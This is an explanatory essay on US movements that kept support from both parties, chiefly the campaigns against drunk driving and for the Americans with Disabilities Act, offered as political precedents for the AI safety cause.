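# Mass issue movements that stayed bipartisan, as precedents for AI safety

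## What does it mean for a mass cause to stay bipartisan?

A mass issue movement is a sustained campaign by many ordinary citizens for change on one issue, such as abortion, gun ownership or road safety. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats hold nearly all state and national elected offices, so a movement that wants a law has to deal with them. Some movements have become aligned with one party. Others kept support in both for years, including the campaigns against drunk driving and human trafficking, for disability rights and children's online safety, and on opioid addiction. These are possible precedents for AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, on which the parties have begun to diverge ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections.

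A cause is bipartisan when substantial numbers of both Republicans and Democrats support it. This definition has to specify voters or officials, because voters may agree on an issue that divides their representatives, and representatives may vote together on a bill that few voters have heard of. Partisan capture happens when supporting a cause comes to mark a person as belonging to one party. A captured cause can still win, but its chances then depend on how well that party does.

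Some movements have sought ties to a party. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) notes that American movements have not managed to create lasting parties of their own, and that they have had more influence by forming a durable connection with one of the two major parties. The labor and civil rights movements did this with the Democrats, and the Christian Right and the antiabortion movement did it with the Republicans. Other movements avoided strict alignment so that they could recruit as many members as possible. They judged each candidate by voting record and promises, supported allies and worked against opponents. They gave up influence over a party's platform, though this may matter less than it seems to, since platforms do not bind candidates for Congress.

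### Consensus movements and conflict movements

The sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson distinguish consensus movements from conflict movements in a 1992 chapter, "Consensus Movements, Conflict Movements, and the Cooptation of Civic and State Infrastructures". A consensus movement has a goal with wide support and little organised opposition in the population it addresses. A conflict movement, such as the labor movement or either side of the abortion dispute, has the support of a minority or a slim majority and faces organised opponents. McCarthy and Wolfson built the theory on the campaign against drunk driving. Politicians found it expedient to support this cause because, as The Communication Initiative observes, hardly anyone was likely to oppose it.

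A movement without enemies has a practical advantage, which is the "cooptation" in their title. It can use churches' meeting rooms, civic clubs' mailing lists, and the staff and money of police departments and government agencies. A conflict movement has to build much more of this for itself, because a school or police department that lends its name to one side offends the other.

Della Porta and Diani, in the second edition of *Social movements*, draw the distinction differently. They say conflict exists when two parties seek control of the same political, economic or cultural power, and each makes demands that would damage the other if met. A consensus movement names no such adversary. It proposes services, self-help and stronger communities, none of which redistribute power.

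The two definitions usually cover the same movements, but not always. Suppose 85 percent of the public wants an industry to pay for harm it has caused, and nobody outside the industry organises against the idea. McCarthy and Wolfson's test, applied to the general public, would class a campaign for payment as close to a consensus movement. Della Porta and Diani's test would class it as a conflict movement, because it makes a costly claim on a named opponent. The first test is more useful for questions about parties because it depends on how the public divides, while the second is a better guide to how hard opponents will fight back.

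Della Porta and Diani add that no real movement fits a pure type, and that several processes usually operate in the same campaign. One is the coalition, in which groups ally against an explicit opponent and pool their resources for a particular purpose, while their members stay loyal to their own organisations. A conservative church network and a liberal advocacy group can therefore press for the same bill without sharing an identity or having to persuade their members that the other is right about anything else.

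Scholars still distinguish consensus movements from conflict movements. *Decision-making and leverage at Fridays for Future*, a German study of the school-strike climate movement, lists this distinction as one of three dimensions on which scholars compare movements, along with structure and degree of institutionalisation. *Consensus Social Movements and the Catholic Worker* (2012) uses "consensus movement" in an unrelated sense, based on Quaker and indigenous ways of reaching decisions. There the term refers to how a group governs itself, not how many people agree with it.

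### Does breadth cost a movement its power?

Not everyone sees consensus as an asset. In 1989 the sociologist John Lofland called the pairing of American towns with Soviet ones "derailed dissent". He meant that people alarmed by the Cold War put their energy into friendly exchanges that few could object to and that did little to pressure any government.

Michael Schwartz and Shuva Paul put the objection most bluntly in the subtitle of *Resource mobilization versus the mobilization of people*, where they write that consensus movements "cannot be instruments of social change". On their view, a consensus movement gains breadth by giving up the power to force change. Their reasoning, as reconstructed here, is that the movement depends on resources from established institutions, which give freely while the cause doesn't threaten their interests. But any substantial change harms someone's interests,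 and when the movement pursues it, the institutions can withdraw their support. By then the movement has not organised people who are ready to strike, boycott or otherwise cause disruption without that support.

*Minority Influence and Degrowth-Oriented Pro-environmental Conflict* reviews psychological research that suggests the same. According to that research, activist minorities change minds by creating a conflict that their audience has to think through. Activists who promote a norm that the whole society already appears to accept may create no such conflict, and may come across as extremists or fools for insisting on it. The same research describes how a minority can avoid this problem by negotiating flexibly with the population while keeping a hard line against institutions that hold power. If that works, a movement can have consensus among voters while it is in conflict with those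 institutions.

Academic specialists seem to think that disruption can work for a cause with wide support. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 experts in sociology, political science and related fields ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success, and 69 percent thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues that already have high public awareness and support. The survey collected expert opinion and did not measure outcomes. The experts agree with Schwartz and Paul that disruption matters, but do not treat wide support as an obstacle to it.

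The timing of pressure also matters. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into getting an issue onto the agenda, settling the content of a bill, passing it and carrying it out, and they report that protest has the most influence at the agenda stage. A consensus movement may succeed at that stage and then struggle over content, because people who agree that a problem exists may still disagree about who should pay to fix it. Amenta and colleagues also find scholars divided on whether movements in general have much political influence, so any absolute claim about what movements cannot do should be treated with caution. Schwartz and Paul's claim can at least be tested, since it fails if a movement with broad support in both parties obtains a law that imposes real costs on someone who was able to resist.

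### How an issue becomes partisan

In June 1964 the Senate passed the Civil Rights Act, which outlawed racial segregation in public accommodations and discrimination in employment, by 73 votes to 27. Judged by legislators' votes, the law was bipartisan: 27 of the 33 Republicans and 46 of the 67 Democrats voted for it, so Republicans were more united in favour. Within weeks, however, the Republican Party nominated Barry Goldwater, one of the six Republican senators who had voted no, to run for president against Lyndon Johnson, the Democrat who had signed the act.

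*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, is the standard account of how an issue that cuts across the parties comes to divide them. Its central case is race. The process starts with leaders, since politicians who are losing on existing issues have a reason to look for a new one that might split the winning side. Most such attempts fail, so issue evolution is rare. When leaders do take visibly different sides, voters begin to see a difference between the parties. Over the following years, some voters switch parties, and new voters already know of the difference when they choose a party. Carmines and Stimson found a sharp initial movement, then slow growth over a long period.

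In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller explained why attentive voters move early. A political message has to be received before it can have any effect, and people who follow politics closely receive more messages. They are also better at recognising which messages come from their own side, and they resist the rest. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that tells followers which side their party takes. Zaller's model predicts a pattern that can be checked in surveys. While leaders of both parties agree, the most attentive citizens of both parties support the shared position most strongly, but once leaders divide, these citizens are the furthest apart.

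There is evidence that voters often take their positions from politicians, rather than the reverse. A single survey can't establish which came first, because it shows only that people's views match their party's. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security (public pension) contributions in private accounts. As the campaign went on, views on the proposal lined up more closely with vote choice. The repeated interviews suggest this was mostly because people learned where their preferred candidate stood and then adopted his position, not because they chose a candidate on the issue. Lenz found the same pattern in a number of other cases, though he also found that voters judge politicians on performance, such as the state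 of the economy.

Activists and donors then make the division hard to reverse. They staff campaigns, give money and vote in primaries, where a party's supporters choose its candidates. Once most of a party's activists hold one view, a candidate who holds the other has trouble getting nominated. As dissenting officeholders retire or lose, people who share the activists' view replace them. The party's position hardens largely through this turnover, so few individuals need to change their minds.

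Early polling is therefore a weak forecast of whether a cause will stay bipartisan. When a question is unfamiliar, large majorities in both parties may agree only because no leader has yet given voters a reason to disagree.

Parties can also divide over an issue when they agree on the goal. A party owns an issue when voters think it handles that issue better than the other party does. John Petrocik, who developed the theory of issue ownership in a 1996 article on presidential elections, argued that candidates try to make elections about the issues their own party owns. Much of this reputation is old and comes from the groups a party represents. Democrats, for instance, have long had the advantage on social welfare. On matters of performance, such as the economy, a party holds what Petrocik called a lease, which it can lose after a bad period in office. When one party owns an issue, it has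 a reason to keep talking about it and the other party has a reason to change the subject, even if both parties' voters want the same result.

### Four ways to measure it

Whether a cause is bipartisan involves four separate questions. The first is how officials from each party vote in the legislature. The second is how much voters' attitudes differ by party, which is measured by the opinion gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who hold a view. The third is which party voters trust to handle the issue better, also called issue ownership. The fourth is which party people vote for when the issue has high salience for them, meaning that they give it great weight when they choose a candidate.

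Two hypothetical state bills show how far these can diverge. One would require carbon monoxide alarms in rented homes, and the other would cap towing companies' fees.

| Measure | Alarms in rented homes | Cap on towing fees |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators voting yes | 45 of 50 Democrats, 42 of 50 Republicans | 44 of 50 Democrats, 6 of 50 Republicans |
| Voters in favour | 84% of Democrats, 77% of Republicans (gap: 7 points) | 81% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans (gap: 2 points) |
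| Party voters trust more on the issue | Democrats 46%, Republicans 17%, neither 37% | Democrats 24%, Republicans 23%, neither 53% |
| Votes of people who rank the issue first | 80% Democratic, 20% Republican | 51% Democratic, 49% Republican |

The alarm bill looks safely bipartisan in the roll call and the opinion poll. But a Republican legislator gains little by voting for it, because the people who care most about alarms mostly vote for the other party. If landlords start to complain, few of his own voters will press him to keep supporting it. The towing bill is popular with voters of both parties and isn't identified with either, yet most Republican legislators oppose it, perhaps because towing companies influence them and few voters are watching. If those legislators began to attack the cap in public, that would be an elite cue, and the two-point gap between the parties' voters might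 widen.

Each measure can also mislead by itself. Legislative leaders largely choose which bills come to a vote, so a long list of near-unanimous votes may mean that they let through only the mild ones. The opinion gap can be small when a cause is unpopular in both parties. If 30 percent of one party and 32 percent of the other support it, the gap is two points. Answers to trust questions partly reflect people's general feelings about the parties. When few people rank an issue first, it is hard to estimate how they vote. If 3 percent of a sample of 1,000 do so, the estimate rests on 30 people and has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Even with a larger sample, Lenz's problem remains, since these people may have chosen the party first and the issue afterwards.

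### Federal power, state power and the scope of AI safety

A cause can be bipartisan at the federal level but not at the state level, or the reverse. A federal law has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Under Senate rules, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so most federal legislation needs some votes from both parties.

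Each state has its own legislature, governor and courts, and broad authority over health, safety and crime. Each also has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who is elected in most states and can sue companies on the public's behalf. One party often controls a whole state government and can act without the other's help. Congress can override state law in the areas the Constitution assigns to it, a power called preemption, and can influence states by attaching conditions to federal money. People who agree entirely about a harm may therefore still disagree about which level of government should deal with it.

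The breadth of the term "AI safety" complicates all four measures. The term covers harms to particular users, as when a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to hurt himself. It also covers fraud with imitated voices, the use of AI in attacks on computer networks, and catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties, escapes human control or ends humanity. A parent who wants limits on chatbots for children and a researcher who wants limits on the most powerful systems may both describe their cause as AI safety, but they need different laws, which would burden different people. Support from both parties for the parent's bill is therefore only weak evidence that both would support the researcher's.

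## How did the campaign against drunk driving win both parties?

The campaign against drunk driving, McCarthy and Wolfson's model of a consensus movement, began long after officials knew the size of the problem. A 1968 federal report by the physician William Haddon and his colleague A. Benjamin Kelley estimated that alcohol played a part in 800,000 crashes a year in the United States, which killed 25,000 people. They warned that the country was ignoring a major public health problem, and it continued to do so for about ten years. The historian Barron Lerner writes in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* that drunk drivers who killed someone often pleaded guilty to a minor charge. Police and prosecutors said the victims had been in the wrong place at the wrong time.

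Meanwhile, 29 states lowered their drinking ages between 1970 and 1975, and crashes among teenagers then rose significantly, according to *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar, 1996). The usual explanation for the lower ages is that after the Twenty-sixth Amendment gave 18-year-olds the vote in 1971, people old enough to vote, or to fight in Vietnam, seemed old enough to drink.

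### Mothers, chapters and state laws

In May 1980 a drunk driver killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked beside a road in Fair Oaks, California. Police had recently arrested the same man for another drunken hit-and-run. That September her mother, Candy Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers (MADD), later renamed Mothers Against Drunk Driving. She worked with Cindi Lamb of Maryland, whose daughter had been paralysed at five months old by a driver who had drunk two pints of whiskey for breakfast. Doris Aiken, a journalist in upstate New York, had founded Remove Intoxicated Drivers in 1978, but MADD soon became the leading organisation.

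Lightner kept going to the offices of California's Democratic governor, Jerry Brown, until she had made her case for a state task force. She also appeared on national television. Reporters had shown little interest in Haddon's totals, but they came for the story of one child. Psychologists have since studied this contrast in experiments on named victims. John Volpe, a former transportation secretary, told Congress in 1983 that ten or twelve years earlier he had felt lucky to get one television camera to a hearing on drunk driving, for perhaps ten minutes. Four cameras came to a hearing he held in Oklahoma City in the 1980s, and two stayed all day.

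By 1985 MADD had over 300 chapters and 600,000 volunteers, and Lerner counts more than 700 new state laws on drunk driving by the middle of the decade. These laws closed loopholes, stiffened penalties and lowered the blood alcohol level at which driving became an offence, which had been as high as 0.15 percent in some states. MADD was not responsible for all of the change, since thirteen states had already raised their drinking ages between 1976 and 1980, when it hardly existed.

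Lerner argues that the campaign won broad support because it combined two kinds of politics. Its methods, and the "Mothers" in its name, came from the civil rights movement, the protests against the Vietnam War and 1970s feminism. Its demands suited the conservatism of Ronald Reagan's presidency, with its "wars" on crime and drugs and its concern for the rights of crime victims. This is a historian's interpretation that nobody has tested against rival explanations, but it fits what politicians did. Liberals could support MADD as a public health campaign and conservatives could support it as a campaign against criminals, without accepting each other's reasons. Blaming individual offenders rather than brewers also helped.

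### The 1984 drinking age law

Congress first tried rewards, offering extra safety grants in October 1982 to states that acted against drunk driving. A drinking age of 21 was among the criteria. Both chambers approved the bill unanimously, and the drinks industry generally supported it. Agreement was easy because states that did nothing would keep their existing funding.

The next step, passing a national minimum drinking age, was harder. Grant (2011), in *Politics, Policy Analysis, and the Passage of the National Minimum Drinking Age*, reconstructs it from hearings and a chronology by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. Grant's research was funded by Choose Responsibility, a group critical of the age limit of 21, which is a reason for some caution about his judgments, but less about the dates and votes he reports.

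In January 1983 a Gallup poll found that 77 percent of Americans wanted a uniform drinking age of 21. A commission on drunk driving, appointed by Reagan and chaired by Volpe, formally recommended one that November. Members of Congress disagreed about the means. One bill would have banned sales to people under 21 nationwide, while others would have taken highway money from states with a lower age. Reagan wanted neither, and in January 1984 he publicly rejected the commission's recommendation. His administration held that the states should decide.

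Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, had a local reason to keep pushing for a national drinking age of 21. New Jersey had raised its drinking age to 21 in 1983, but its young people could still drive to New York, where the age was lower, and drive home drunk. Campaigners called such state lines "blood borders". His National Minimum Drinking Age Act would withhold part of a state's federal highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public. The penalty would be 5 percent in its first year and 10 percent in its second. Congress made the 10 percent penalty permanent in 1986 and much later cut it to 8 percent.

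On June 7, 1984, the Democratic-controlled House attached a version to a highway bill. Six days later Reagan's transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, announced that the administration now supported the idea. On June 26 the Republican-controlled Senate adopted Lautenberg's amendment by 81 votes to 16, a count that Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 529* confirms. It then passed the amended bill by voice vote, which is why some accounts mention only a voice vote. Republicans held 55 seats and Democrats 45, so most senators in each party must have voted for the amendment, even if all 16 opponents and the three senators who didn't vote came from the same party.

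Reagan signed the act on July 17. He said the problem had outgrown the individual states, and he cited falls in teenage driving deaths of 26 percent in New Jersey, 23 percent in Illinois and 31 percent in Michigan after those states raised their drinking ages. He may not have signed out of conviction alone, since an election was less than four months away and three-quarters of the public wanted the law.

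### Why a condition on money was easier to accept

The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition in 1933, left the regulation of alcohol largely to the states. A federal ban on sales to people under 21 would have overridden them in an area where their authority was unusually explicit. Under a funding condition, state legislatures still set the drinking age and state police still enforced it. A state could refuse and give up a tenth of its highway money, so conservatives who disliked federal power could believe, with some justification, that the states still had a choice. Congress had already used this method in 1974 to get a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour.

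South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, thought the choice was a sham and sued. Nine other states supported its appeal. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court upheld the act by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion laid down five tests for attaching conditions to federal money:

- The spending must serve the general welfare.
- Congress must state the condition unambiguously.
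- The condition must relate to the federal interest in the programme that the money pays for.
- The condition must not require states to do anything unconstitutional.
- The offer must not be coercive.

The majority thought that the threat of losing a small share of highway funds pressured states but didn't compel them. In 2012, however, the Court found coercion when Congress put at risk all of a state's existing funding for Medicaid, the health insurance program for the poor. Sandra Day O'Connor, a Reagan appointee, dissented in the 1987 case because she thought the link between drinking ages and road building was too weak. The rule stopped a 19-year-old from drinking even if he had no plans to drive, and it did nothing about 40-year-old drunk drivers. The other dissenter, William Brennan, was one of the Court's leading liberals, so the justices didn't split along ideological lines.

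Outside the courts, student groups, the restaurant and drinks trades, and the Conservative Party of New York opposed the act. Some states complied reluctantly. Miron and Tetelbaum note in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* that Texas and Kansas passed laws allowing the drinking age to drop back once the federal penalty expired. Jim Burnett, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, had warned Congress in 1983 that people in the South and West resented federally imposed standards, and that police and courts there tended to give those standards little weight.

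The act is evidence, though not strong evidence, against Schwartz and Paul's claim that consensus movements can't bring about change. It took legal customers away from businesses that had lobbied to keep them, but the people who lost most were aged 18 to 20, an age group with low turnout and few lobbyists. Grant also found that the organised opponents had less experience of policymaking than the safety groups and little skill in analysing data.

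The compromise on federal power did not last either. Reagan's own administration opposed another drunk driving bill in 1988. In 1995 the Senate voted to withhold highway money from states that failed to set a stricter alcohol limit for drivers below the drinking age. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 277* shows Democrats voting 42 to 4 in favour and Republicans 32 to 22 against. In 1998 the Senate voted 62 to 32 for a similar penalty on states without a 0.08 percent limit for all drivers, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00020*. Los Angeles Times' *Senate Presses States for Tough Drunk-Driving Standard* reports that Don Nickles, an Oklahoma Republican, called the threat to highway money a dagger and a violation of states' rights. Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican who co-sponsored the amendment, replied that Reagan had relied on the same common sense in 1984.

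### Did the law save lives?

Lerner gives 17,000 drunk driving deaths for 1985, down from 25,000. Cars and roads had also become safer, so the campaign can't account for the whole drop. Researchers still dispute how much the drinking age contributed.

The evidence before Congress in 1984 was thin. One researcher, Alexander Wagenaar, had produced four estimates from two states. In Michigan, after the drinking age went up, crashes in which police reported that a young driver had been drinking fell by 31 percent, while a less direct but more reliable measure fell by 18 percent. In Maine, the police-reported crashes rose slightly and the second measure fell by 19 percent. Grant found that supporters of the act quoted the 31 percent fall and opponents quoted the rise in Maine. Hardly anyone mentioned the similar falls of 18 and 19 percent.

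Federal officials later estimated that the age limit of 21 had saved 21,887 lives by 2002. The best-known support for a large effect comes from *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2009), which used regression discontinuity to compare people a few weeks short of their 21st birthday with people a few weeks past it. The two groups are much alike, except that the older group can buy alcohol legally, so legal access is the likely cause of any jump in the death rate at the birthday. Deaths in motor vehicles jumped by about 14 percent.

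The same economists later estimated the effect of lowering the drinking age to 18 in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011). They combined the birthday evidence with evidence from state law changes in the 1970s and 1980s. According to a summary of the article, Conversable Economist's *the case against reducing the drinking age* (2011), the lower age would lead to about 8 additional deaths a year for every 100,000 people between 18 and 21. In a population of 10 million people of that age, this would be 800 additional deaths a year.

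Miron and Tetelbaum object that a jump at 21 may only reflect gaining legal access to alcohol, whatever the legal age. If new drinkers are dangerous drivers at any age, raising the drinking age postpones some deaths rather than preventing them. In their own study, they tracked traffic deaths among people aged 18 to 20 in every state from 1976 to 2005. They controlled for permanent differences between states, nationwide events in a given year, each state's existing trend, unemployment, beer taxes and other influences. Across all states, a drinking age of 21 was associated with about 8 percent fewer deaths.

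They then divided the states by when each raised the drinking age. In states that raised it after 1984, under federal pressure, the estimated reduction in deaths was under 1 percent. The national result came from states that had raised it earlier by choice, and even there the effect faded. Deaths fell by about 17 percent in the year of the change, but the estimated reduction over the next two years was only 5 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

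Their conclusion that federal pressure achieved nothing is stronger than their data support. The standard error for the late states implies a 95 percent range from about 8 percent fewer deaths to about 7 percent more, which is consistent with no effect or with one as large as the national average. Grant's review of later studies comparing many states over many years puts the average reduction at 6 or 7 percent.

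Research on older drinkers also counts against the idea that the law only postpones deaths. *Long Term Effects of Minimum Legal Drinking Age Laws* (Kaestner and Yarnoff, 2011) compared adults who could always drink legally between 18 and 20 with adults who never could. Among men, the first group had about 10 percent more fatal accidents later in life, but women showed no such difference. *Alcohol-Induced Deaths and the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (DeSimone, 2017) found that deaths with alcohol as a direct medical cause jumped by 30 to 50 percent at age 21 in data from 2007 to 2015. These deaths are separate from crashes, but the jump shows that reaching the legal drinking age still affects deaths from alcohol.

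The law probably saved lives, though fewer than its sponsors promised, and the added effect of the federal penalty remains uncertain. The gap between early and late states suggests that local support contributed to the law's effect. States that acted voluntarily may have had stronger campaigns and police more willing to enforce the law. A federal penalty could make the other states change their statutes without strengthening their campaigns or enforcement.

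### MADD's founder leaves and the goal widens

Lightner left MADD in 1985. In 2002 she told *The Washington Times* that it had become far more "neo-prohibitionist" than she had ever wanted, and that she had started it to deal with drunk driving, not alcohol. Libertarians and the drinks industry made the same complaint. In 2000, John Doyle of the American Beverage Institute argued that existing rules were already turning responsible social drinkers into outcasts. The early campaign had targeted drivers like the one who killed Cari Lightner, and nobody wanted to defend them. A lower alcohol limit might catch someone who had two glasses of wine with dinner, which describes many more voters.

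The latest dispute is over a law that also affects people who don't drink. In January 2019 a driver with nearly four times the legal alcohol level killed the Abbas family, a Michigan couple and their three children, in Kentucky. Lawmakers named the HALT Drunk Driving Act after the family and put it into the infrastructure law that President Joe Biden signed in 2021. The act requires new cars to have technology that passively detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* lists the options open to regulators, including sensors that sample the air in the car, fingertip readers and cameras that track the driver's eyes.

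Opponents call this a "kill switch". Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said it would let the government control people's cars. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, described a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then shuts down because the swerve registers as impairment. Chris Swonger, head of the Distilled Spirits Council, denies that the law involves any switch, government control or sharing of data. His drinks lobby is an unusual ally for MADD, but it may support the device because it stops drunk drivers without restricting alcohol sales. Carmakers bear the cost, and their trade association told regulators that one false alarm in 10,000 trips could strand thousands of sober drivers a day.

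Massie has twice asked the House to block money for the mandate, in November 2023 and January 2026, and failed both times. The party counts come from The Federalist's *house republicans help dems preserve kill switch mandate* (2023) for the first attempt and International Business Times UK for the second. The table shows both attempts alongside the two earlier Senate votes.

| Vote | Republicans on MADD's side | Democrats on MADD's side |
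|---|---|---|
| Senate, 1984: penalty for a drinking age under 21 | at least 36 of 55 | at least 26 of 45 |
| Senate, 1995: penalty for lax limits on under-age drivers | 22 of 54 | 42 of 46 |
| House, 2023: keep funding the technology mandate | 19 of 218 | 210 of 212 |
| House, 2026: keep funding the technology mandate | 57 of 217 | 211 of 215 |

These votes concern different measures in different chambers, so they don't show a trend, but Democrats have been close to unanimous since 1995, and most Republicans have voted the other way. This falls short of partisan capture, because the Republican opponents object to a device and a federal order, and none of them defends drunk driving. Republican support for the mandate also tripled between 2023 and 2026, perhaps because the agency writing the rule by then answered to a Republican president. Yet the mandate is now associated with one party,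 as the drinking age never was. For example, Fox News headlined its report on a repeal bill by the Pennsylvania Republican Scott Perry *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* (McGreevy, 2026).

In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to block the money. According to Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*, two Republicans and one Democrat, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez of Washington, sponsored the amendment. The amendment became part of a spending bill that still had to pass the full House and the Senate. In response, MADD (2026) cited an insurance industry institute's estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in place. Drunk driving kills somewhat more than 10,000 Americans a year, so the estimate seems to hold only if nearly every car has the system and the system rarely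 misses a drunk driver.

Regulators have not settled the technical question of whether any system can do that without stopping sober drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has warned that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions of errors a year. Fix (2026), a critic of the mandate, reported in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that the agency had still issued no regulations as of late October 2026.

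## How did the Americans with Disabilities Act get large majorities in both parties?

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 imposed costs on far more people than the drinking age law had. It bars employers, shops, restaurants, transport operators and state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people, and often requires them to spend money, for example on a ramp or a sign language interpreter. Yet the Senate passed it by 76 votes to 8 in September 1989, and the House passed it by 403 to 20 in May 1990. Republicans held 45 Senate seats and about 175 House seats, so even if every opponent was a Republican, most Republicans who voted in each chamber must have supported it.

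The fullest account of how the act won large majorities in both parties is *Equality of Opportunity* (Young, 1997), for which Young interviewed 54 participants. He wrote it for the National Council on Disability, the federal agency that produced the first draft of the act, so he may give that agency more credit than an outsider would.

### Section 504 and the sit-ins

The ADA grew out of Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, a single sentence that prohibits discrimination against disabled people in any programme that receives federal money. Congressional staff members added it late in the drafting, and no member of Congress mentioned it in the floor debate. The staff seem to have worried that the government would train disabled people for work and employers would then turn them away.

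Section 504 had little effect without detailed regulations, and the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all put off issuing them. On April 5, 1977, disabled activists demonstrated at federal offices in Washington and nine other cities. More than 100 people occupied the San Francisco office for over three weeks, although some depended on attendants, medication or catheters. Officials tried to cut off their food and telephones, but local grocers and the Black Panthers fed them. Joseph Califano, Carter's cabinet secretary responsible for the regulations, signed them unchanged on April 28. Young thinks Califano would have had to sign eventually, but that the protests made it very hard for him to weaken the regulations first.

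The occupiers had allies on the Bay Area left, but the administration they defeated was Democratic. In 1981 the new Republican president, Ronald Reagan, put his vice president, George H. W. Bush, in charge of a task force on reducing regulation, and the Section 504 rules were among its early targets. One leaked proposal would have let organisations that received federal money weigh the cost of helping a disabled person against that person's "social value". The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), which activists from Berkeley had founded in 1980, led the opposition, and by 1983 the White House had received more than 40,000 letters.

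The campaigners also had a personal connection to Bush's chief counsel, C. Boyden Gray. Evan Kemp, who ran a disability rights centre in Washington, had played bridge with Gray for years and used the friendship to explain to him what the changes would do. The letters had already given Gray a political reason to listen. In March 1983 Bush wrote to Kemp that the rules would stay as they were. It is unclear whether the friendship would have been enough without the letters.

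### A first draft from Reagan's appointees

Reagan had meanwhile replaced every member of the National Council on the Handicapped, as the agency was then called. One of his appointees was Justin Dart, a Texas Republican who had used a wheelchair since he caught polio in his teens. Dart visited every state at his own expense and met more than 2,000 people, many of whom complained of discrimination and weak laws against it. The council's 1983 report called for laws guaranteeing equal rights, but the administration wouldn't pay to print it. Congress made the council independent in 1984 and ordered it to review all federal disability programmes.

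The result was *Toward Independence* (1986), which mainly recommended a comprehensive law against disability discrimination. Council members called this an "equal opportunity" law because they thought "civil rights" would remind conservatives of affirmative action. They also agreed not to ask for more funding, and presented independence and work as ways to reduce spending on benefits. About a week before publication, a White House official threatened to block the report, calling it "so liberal, Ted Kennedy wouldn't produce it". His superior allowed its publication, but without the presidential seal.

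Congress took no action, so the council drafted a bill. Robert Burgdorf, a lawyer on its staff, finished the draft in August 1987. Lowell Weicker, a Republican senator from Connecticut, and Tony Coelho, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced it in April 1988. They did not expect it to pass that year, but they wanted to publicize it during the presidential election and win the candidates' support. Bush endorsed disability rights in his campaign. Weicker lost his seat that November, and Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, took over as Senate sponsor.

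Young argues that the council "rooted the ADA in Republican soil", which made it hard to dismiss as a liberal bill. This is plausible, though the Reagan White House had resisted the council's work more than once. Bush's support probably mattered more, since he was the party's leader by the time Congress voted.

### Family ties across party lines

The leading supporters had something in common besides politics.

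| Supporter | Part in the law | Tie to disability |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Dart, Republican | Toured the states and built public support | Used a wheelchair after polio |
| Lowell Weicker, Republican | First Senate sponsor | Son with Down's syndrome |
| Tony Coelho, Democrat | First House sponsor | Had epilepsy |
| Tom Harkin, Democrat | Senate sponsor from 1989 | Deaf brother |
| Edward Kennedy, Democrat | Senate committee chairman | Sister with an intellectual disability; son who lost a leg to cancer |
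| Bob Dole, Republican | Senate party leader who backed the bill | Lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War |
| Orrin Hatch, Republican | Settled the dispute over HIV | Brother-in-law whom polio had paralysed |
| George H. W. Bush, Republican | Endorsed and signed the law | Several relatives, including a son with dyslexia |

Disability affects families of every party, income and region, so a Republican leader was about as likely as a Democratic one to have first-hand experience of it. Such experience also affected how officials behaved in private. When council members brought *Toward Independence* to Bush in 1986, a planned ten-minute photo session turned into a discussion of nearly an hour, in which he talked about his own family.

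But personal ties can't explain the whole vote. The council put the number of disabled Americans at about 36 million, so most members of Congress probably had a disabled relative or friend, including those who voted no. The ties better explain why a few powerful people spent so much time on the bill. Everyone else was getting the same cue from leaders of both parties to support it.

### The bargain with business

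The council's first proposal would have required businesses to remove all existing barriers within two to five years unless they obtained a waiver. Harkin and Kennedy rewrote the bill into something with a better chance of passing, and in the summer of 1989 senators negotiated over it with the Bush administration. The administration accepted very broad coverage. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had opened only hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but the ADA would apply to nearly every business that serves the public. In return, the sponsors gave up the right of customers to sue those businesses for damages. The main terms of the final law were:

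- An employer must make reasonable accommodations for a qualified worker unless this would cause "undue hardship", meaning significant difficulty or expense in relation to the employer's resources.
- Existing shops and restaurants must remove barriers only where this is "readily achievable", while new buildings must be accessible from the start.
- The employment rules applied from July 1992 to employers with at least 25 workers and from July 1994 to those with at least 15. Smaller employers are exempt.
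- A customer who sues a business can win a court order and legal fees. Only the federal attorney general can seek damages for customers, along with fines.

The law sets no fixed dollar amount for "undue hardship", so a large bank might have to pay for an interpreter when a corner shop would not. The phrase came from the Section 504 regulations, so lawyers on both sides already had some idea of how it worked.

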